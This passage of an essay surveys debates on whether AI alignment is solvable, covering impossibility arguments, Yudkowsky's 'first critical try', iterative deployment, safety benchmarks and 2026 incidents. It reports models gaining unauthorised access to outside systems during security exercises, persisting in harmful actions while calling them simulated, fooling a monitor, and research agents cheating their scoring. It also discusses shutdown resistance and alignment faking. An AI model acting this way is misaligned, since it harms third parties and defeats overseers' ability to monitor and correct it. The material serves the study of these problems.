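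Gumbau Mezquita also rejects the plan of having one AI supervise another. A supervisor able to examine everything a general AI might do must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. This argument holds only if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the AI is safe. The supervisor could instead require a proof of safety with every proposed change, check the proof line by line, and refuse any change without one. Checking a proof takes much less intelligence than finding it. Gumbau Mezquita calls such methods sacrifices because each gives up some freedom to self-modify, speed of checking or exactness. He says his results show only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that such systems are unsafe.

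*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a more moderate case. Großmann allows that developers may solve narrow, well-specified problems, but says that nobody can give general guarantees for a system that people can use for anything. He cites Ayushi Agarwal, who showed in 2026 that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For simpler networks, in which information flows only forwards, the problem is *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast in every case. He also cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

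Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. Ball's team showed only that some models defeat every efficient filter, and some networks are easy to check even though the general problem is NP-hard. He argues that the worst case is the right one to consider for anyone who wants a general guarantee. He also argues that a system that is nearly always safe isn't enough, because rare failures add up when people use it millions of times, and can spread if the system copies itself. That is a good reason to demand a very low failure rate, but it doesn't prove that nobody can achieve one.

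He also argues that a group of models may be unsafe even if each model is safe. In one experiment he cites, groups of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude reached business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions were less ethical. Großmann notes that no experiment of this kind established that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with. If the pattern holds for better models, developers will have to verify groups of models as well as individual ones.

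### Whether there is time

Yudkowsky has worried most about time, which none of these theorems covers. In 2008 he accepted that Friendly AI might be humanly impossible for many vaguely plausible reasons, which he didn't list, but he thought it more likely that the problem was solvable and that nobody would get around to solving it in time. He later said that if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about its chances. The problems he and his colleagues had examined seemed to him "of limited complexity and non-magical".

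He made the same distinction more starkly in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. But they have to discover those ideas themselves, and they must succeed on the *first critical try*, his term for the first time an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe if its safety measures failed. Scientists normally find the simple ideas by trying complicated ones that fail, and he thinks the first serious failure here would kill everyone.

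The textbook illustrates his belief that a safe design exists, but it isn't evidence for that belief. People who find Gumbau Mezquita's theorems convincing would expect it to lack some chapters. The forecast depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from machines too weak to cause a catastrophe, and on how long they have to study them. Experimenters who think they can learn a great deal about strong models from weak ones can agree that a safe design exists and still reject the forecast.

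Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, put the chance of successful alignment at about 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after allowing for thoughtful people who disagreed. He meant only alignment with an AI's human operators. He expected governments and companies to spend heavily once the problem became obvious, and pointed out that designers need only one approach that works. He also thought that nobody would be working against a solution. That last reason fails if the AI itself tries to deceive its developers, and heavy spending helps only if the problem becomes obvious early enough.

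One safe design wouldn't be enough by itself. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument, presented as a proof, that the "global" control problem has no solution because somebody could take a program that others had proved safe, strip out its safety features and distribute the result, or could develop a dangerous program independently. But the argument assumes that nobody would stop that person, which depends on who has the necessary computers and who is watching them.

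Companies and governments decide how fast AI develops, and therefore how long researchers have to solve the alignment problem. MIRI now asks them to stop until somebody has solved it. Christiano observed that even a proof that alignment is impossible would help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build one. Großmann objects that MIRI treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, when safety will need continual work as machines and societies change. If he is right, a halt that lasts until the problem is solved would never end. MIRI's supporters could avoid this by naming a level of risk at which development might resume, but they would then need a way to measure how close researchers were to reaching it.

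## What counts as progress

People who want to halt AI development until it is safe enough and people who think it can safely continue both need to know whether safety research is making progress. They often can't agree because they count different things as progress. Supporters of the design view count designs and theorems, and safety engineers count failures and the safety cases that limit them. Experimenters count predictions that came true, and philosophers count questions that have become clear enough to answer.

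*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes an email in which Yudkowsky described how he expected work to go on building an AI that lets people switch it off. People start by joking that holding the switch might be dangerous. They make progress when they realise that nobody knows how to achieve *utility indifference*, which means giving a machine goals under which it doesn't care whether someone switches it off. Without this indifference, the machine will guard the switch if it wants to stay on, or press it if it wants to be off. Next, somebody solves the problem for an ideal machine with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works in real machines. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because anyone who had read it knew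 what remained to be solved.

A safety engineer would give Armstrong little credit for a switch that doesn't work. She would ask how often a laboratory had tried to switch off its own model and how often the model had complied. After 3,000 successful shutdowns and no failures, she could put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent under the conditions tested. A scientist would want the laboratory to correctly predict, before training, which of two models will resist. A philosopher might ask what counts as resisting. If a model explains why tonight is a bad time to switch it off, it may be giving its operator useful information or talking her out of the decision, and the engineer's failure rate depends on which it is doing.

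A laboratory could do well by one of these standards and badly by the others. The proofs concern ideal machines and the measurements concern models that people can still overpower, so anyone who uses either to predict the behaviour of a much stronger machine has to assume that the results carry over.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks that assumption will fail when people most need it. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". His argument has four premises:

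1. Sooner or later, somebody will run an AI that could kill everyone, or take control for good, if its safety measures failed.
2. Until then, people can test their safety measures only on AIs that lack this power.
3. Measures that worked on the weaker AIs may fail on the stronger one, which will have abilities and opportunities that the others never had.
4. If the measures fail then, nobody will be able to find the fault and try again.

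He concludes that people need measures that work the first time, on a kind of machine they have never tested.

If such an AI ever exists, then almost by definition nobody could rehearse with it or recover from its failure. Most of the dispute is about whether safety measures will carry over from weaker machines. A bank manager faces a similar problem with a clerk who has never handled more than £50. The clerk's clean record fits an honest person, but it also fits a thief who thinks £50 isn't worth the risk. The manager only finds out which one she hired when she leaves the clerk alone with £50 million. An AI could cause the same trouble without deliberately waiting for an opportunity, if it had learned a rule that gives good results in small tasks and terrible ones in large tasks.

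Some people reply that AI improves gradually, so there will be no sudden leap from harmless machines to deadly ones. Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress still takes people from failures they can learn from to failures they can't survive, and that safety measures have to work both before and after that change. He is right, but the size of the step still matters. If the last harmless machine is almost as capable as the first deadly one, tests on it are much better evidence of how the deadly one will behave than tests on a simple chatbot. Yudkowsky doubts that the steps will be small, and cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.

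The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. It shows that safety measures *may* fail on the first critical try, but his forecast of extinction requires that they almost certainly will. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to his book with Soares, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds no good case for putting the probability above 98 per cent. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, objected in its review that the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

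Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate jobs, complain that the book's case is unfalsifiable. Nobody can test the last step of the argument in advance, because nobody would survive a result that confirmed it. But people can test a milder version whenever a stronger model appears, by checking whether the methods and measurements that worked on earlier models still work. Yudkowsky should expect some of them to fail unexpectedly, while his critics should expect them to keep working.

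### Learning from each release

OpenAI has argued for relying on such checks. Its early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, which is why, OpenAI says, it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, developers learn to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, watching how people use it and correcting its faults, a practice OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*.

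Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with smaller versions. It was being cautious while learning from release, so a developer can do both.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, defends learning by trial by comparing AI to aircraft. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoped it didn't blow up. Engineers made airliners safe through decades of adjustment, and anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail without being able to design a reliable one. TIME's editors noted that this trial and error had killed thousands of people. But after an early airliner crashed, the engineers were still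 alive to improve the next one. LeCun's comparison is therefore good evidence that people can make a dangerous technology safe if they survive its failures, but it doesn't help with a failure they can't survive.

Iterative deployment therefore works only if the next system resembles the present one closely enough for the lessons to apply, and if its failures are small enough to correct. Gradual progress makes the resemblance more likely but doesn't limit the damage from a failure. OpenAI recognised both problems. It called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it expected that some future models might be too risky to test outside secure, controlled settings.

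Developers can also correct only the faults they notice. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and users and testers can notice 90 of them. With each release, the developer removes half of the noticeable faults that remain. After four releases, about six noticeable faults are left, along with all ten hidden ones. The model is much safer, and by the developer's count 94 per cent of the faults have gone. But nearly two thirds of the remaining faults are hidden, and further releases won't remove them.

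### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

MIRI tried to avoid depending on weak machines by working out in theory how a very capable machine ought to reason. This made its progress hard for outsiders to judge. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made a serious attempt to judge it, asking MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned uncertainty about mathematical statements, and one concerned programs that reason about themselves.

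Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Each of the four written papers went to two of them for review. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy assessed the remaining result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research could make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

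The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce as much in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on alignment and to keep an unusual line of research going, since it wasn't sure of its verdict.

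Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. For three of the four written papers, he thought the most likely verdict from outside reviewers was "meh", at 57 to 65 per cent. He was mostly right about the tone, though he gave the paper on self-reasoning programs only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, and its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. MIRI also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a lukewarm review should not have changed anyone's opinion. But this defence also left donors with no test that MIRI could fail.

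Yudkowsky's email makes the difficulty worse. He expected that methods people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw impressive proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He may be right, since good ideas often look obvious afterwards, but many trivial ideas look obvious too, so a reviewer needs some other way to tell them apart.

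Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He said that two of the papers weren't compelling by themselves but mattered because the effort to combine them had led to logical induction. He attributed the remaining disagreement to his beliefs that aligning a machine without a principled understanding of its reasoning was harder than the advisers thought, and that influencing which kind of powerful AI people would build first was easier than they thought. He hoped that a record of problems solved, or not solved, would eventually make MIRI's mathematical judgement easier to assess.

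In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after receiving a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. It now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. One good review had therefore changed the size of the grant much more than it changed the advisers' view of whether the work would make AI safer. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, and the advisers had expected MIRI's work to be least useful in that situation.

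### Safety scores that rise with ability

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers raised a different objection to MIRI's theorems, which concerned a reasoner that would eventually notice every pattern of a certain kind. A machine that misses a pattern can still be safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty, so the theorems might describe how capable a machine is rather than how safe it is.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can have the same flaw. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores closely tracked both. A company could therefore improve its safety scores just by training a bigger model, and then present the improvement as safety research. Ren and colleagues called this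 "safetywashing".

Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general improvements in ability. For example, larger models score better on a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, because they know more facts. If a new model scores 80, and other models of the same general ability average 79, its developer can credit only one point to its work on honesty.

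The gains still matter despite the correlation, since people are better off with a model that misinforms them less, whatever the cause. But the same growth in ability may make the model more dangerous in other ways. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have also become better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

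The definition in *Safetywashing* would also leave out some useful work. Better reasoning may help a model understand an instruction or foresee an accident, and researchers can't always separate these benefits from general ability. The definition is more useful for deciding who deserves credit for an improvement than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Automated alignment researchers

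One way to separate safety from ability is to keep the same model and change only its behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this under an Anthropic fellowship in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

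Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. A method that raised the score from 40 to 70 per cent closed half the gap, because (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.5. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, so the agents couldn't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

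For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the fault in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. This is direct evidence that alignment results can carry over to somewhat stronger systems. But the original models had only two to seven billion parameters, so even a model 4.7 times larger is small compared with the most capable ones.

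Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the people. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

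The comparison gave the agents two advantages. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't see how it performed and improve it, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, whereas there were only about four human ideas for each fault. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied only by chance, the highest would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value, compared with about one for the best of four. Luck could therefore account for part of the gap on deception, but probably not all of it.

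The claim that the methods largely preserved the models' abilities also needs qualification. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were too small to detect drops below roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

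About 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best involved cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring.

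They also tried something closer to what AI companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was trying to improve its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and such audits can miss a lot, as Anthropic had discovered that summer.

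Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that people can already measure. Nobody has benchmarks for faults that will first appear in stronger models, and some may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment much slower. The agents also tended to have similar ideas. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique. This did no obvious harm when a benchmark could catch a bad idea, but in research that people have to check by judgement, it would increase the risk of the shared errors that Bowkis and colleagues warned of.

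### Tests and incidents in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published its investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the exercises were set up incorrectly and the models did have access. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

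In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that the systems were real, and went on with harmful actions. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record with stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suspects that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

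In July Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later regretted making such a strong claim based on what the models had written. Its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning. These philosophical questions had immediate practical importance, because a model needs better information if it was honestly mistaken and different training if it was making excuses.

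The investigation also showed that Anthropic had learned little from its measurements. Before release, it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it when to stop. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers that a mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the incident, as it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, because the monitor had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

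Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so the result doesn't establish what they would do to a real system.

OpenAI had similar surprises. In July 2026, the month its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a separate trial in which staff used a model that could work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment.

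That conclusion is reasonable but limited. People found the faults, survived them and corrected some of them, as LeCun would expect. But they found them because the models had already misbehaved, and these models weren't powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine that is powerful enough. The incidents are evidence for his premise that measures can fail when a model meets conditions nobody has tested, but not that every such failure will be catastrophic.

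OpenAI's outlook had changed since early 2025. In an essay OpenAI published in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". He expected the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. If he is right, developers will learn less from each release about the next, and it will be harder for OpenAI to rely on the gradual progress on which it based its policy.

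### Leike and Hubinger on how hard alignment remains

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic and know much the same evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that he was more optimistic than ever. Some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had lied or cheated on tests, and he had worried that more such training would make this worse. Instead, automated audits showed large improvements between May and November 2025. In Anthropic's tests, simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated one class of misbehaviour, in which agents turn against the people they work for.

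Leike also considered whether the models behaved better only because they recognised the audits. After Anthropic removed a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, the model became both less aware of them and less misaligned. He concluded that test recognition had a fairly small effect compared with the real improvement. The later incidents involved different faults, so they don't refute him, but they do show that a score near zero for one kind of misbehaviour is little evidence about another. One of the four incidents took place in the same month as his essay, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

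In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, Hubinger agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. He uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty. At the easier end, alignment is like building the steam engine, where people can see what goes wrong and fix it. Further along it is like the Apollo programme, and beyond that like P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks the evidence doesn't rule out Apollo-level difficulty, because researchers have not yet encountered the problems that are expected to make alignment hard.

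He gives two such reasons. The first is that people can still read and judge what a model does, but won't be able to once its work is beyond their understanding. The second is that the misaligned models they have caught were easy to catch, often because the models described their bad intentions in their written reasoning. He is most worried about training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for instance by running a business. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, and it could produce an agent that pretends to be aligned to keep its goals. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20 to 25 per cent, and he still considered it the most serious threat. He had meanwhile lowered his estimate for misalignment that arises just from learning to predict text, from 5 to 10 per cent down to 1 to 5 per cent, because larger models had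 not developed it. Critics of unfalsifiable arguments ought to want estimates that are revised in this way.

Leike accepts most of this. He calls present work alignment "on easy mode" and says aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved. But like Carlsmith, he would leave that problem to an AI system that does research, one that people have reason to trust and that is built while they can still understand its work. Chen and colleagues' results support this plan where faults can be measured. The rest is less certain because Leike reports little progress on teaching models tasks without clear answers, despite much effort in 2025. He hopes to get around this by finding ways to measure more kinds of research and by having models try many ideas and repeat the promising ones.

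Hubinger also wants AIs to do most of the research eventually, but he thinks people must work on the hard parts now. Otherwise they may not know what to ask of the automated researchers or how to judge the answers, and a race between companies may leave no time to find out. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks effort makes a large difference. He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

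Hubinger's "one-shotting alignment" is close to a research programme for Yudkowsky's first critical try. Developers would need a training method they could trust to produce an aligned model even if they couldn't reliably check the finished model. He expects the best evidence to come from researchers practising on models with planted faults until they can predict from a training plan how a model will behave in new situations. Such predictions would satisfy an experimenter, and a safety engineer could use them in a safety case. Developers were still far from making them in 2026. Even with the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and a search of the model's training, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.
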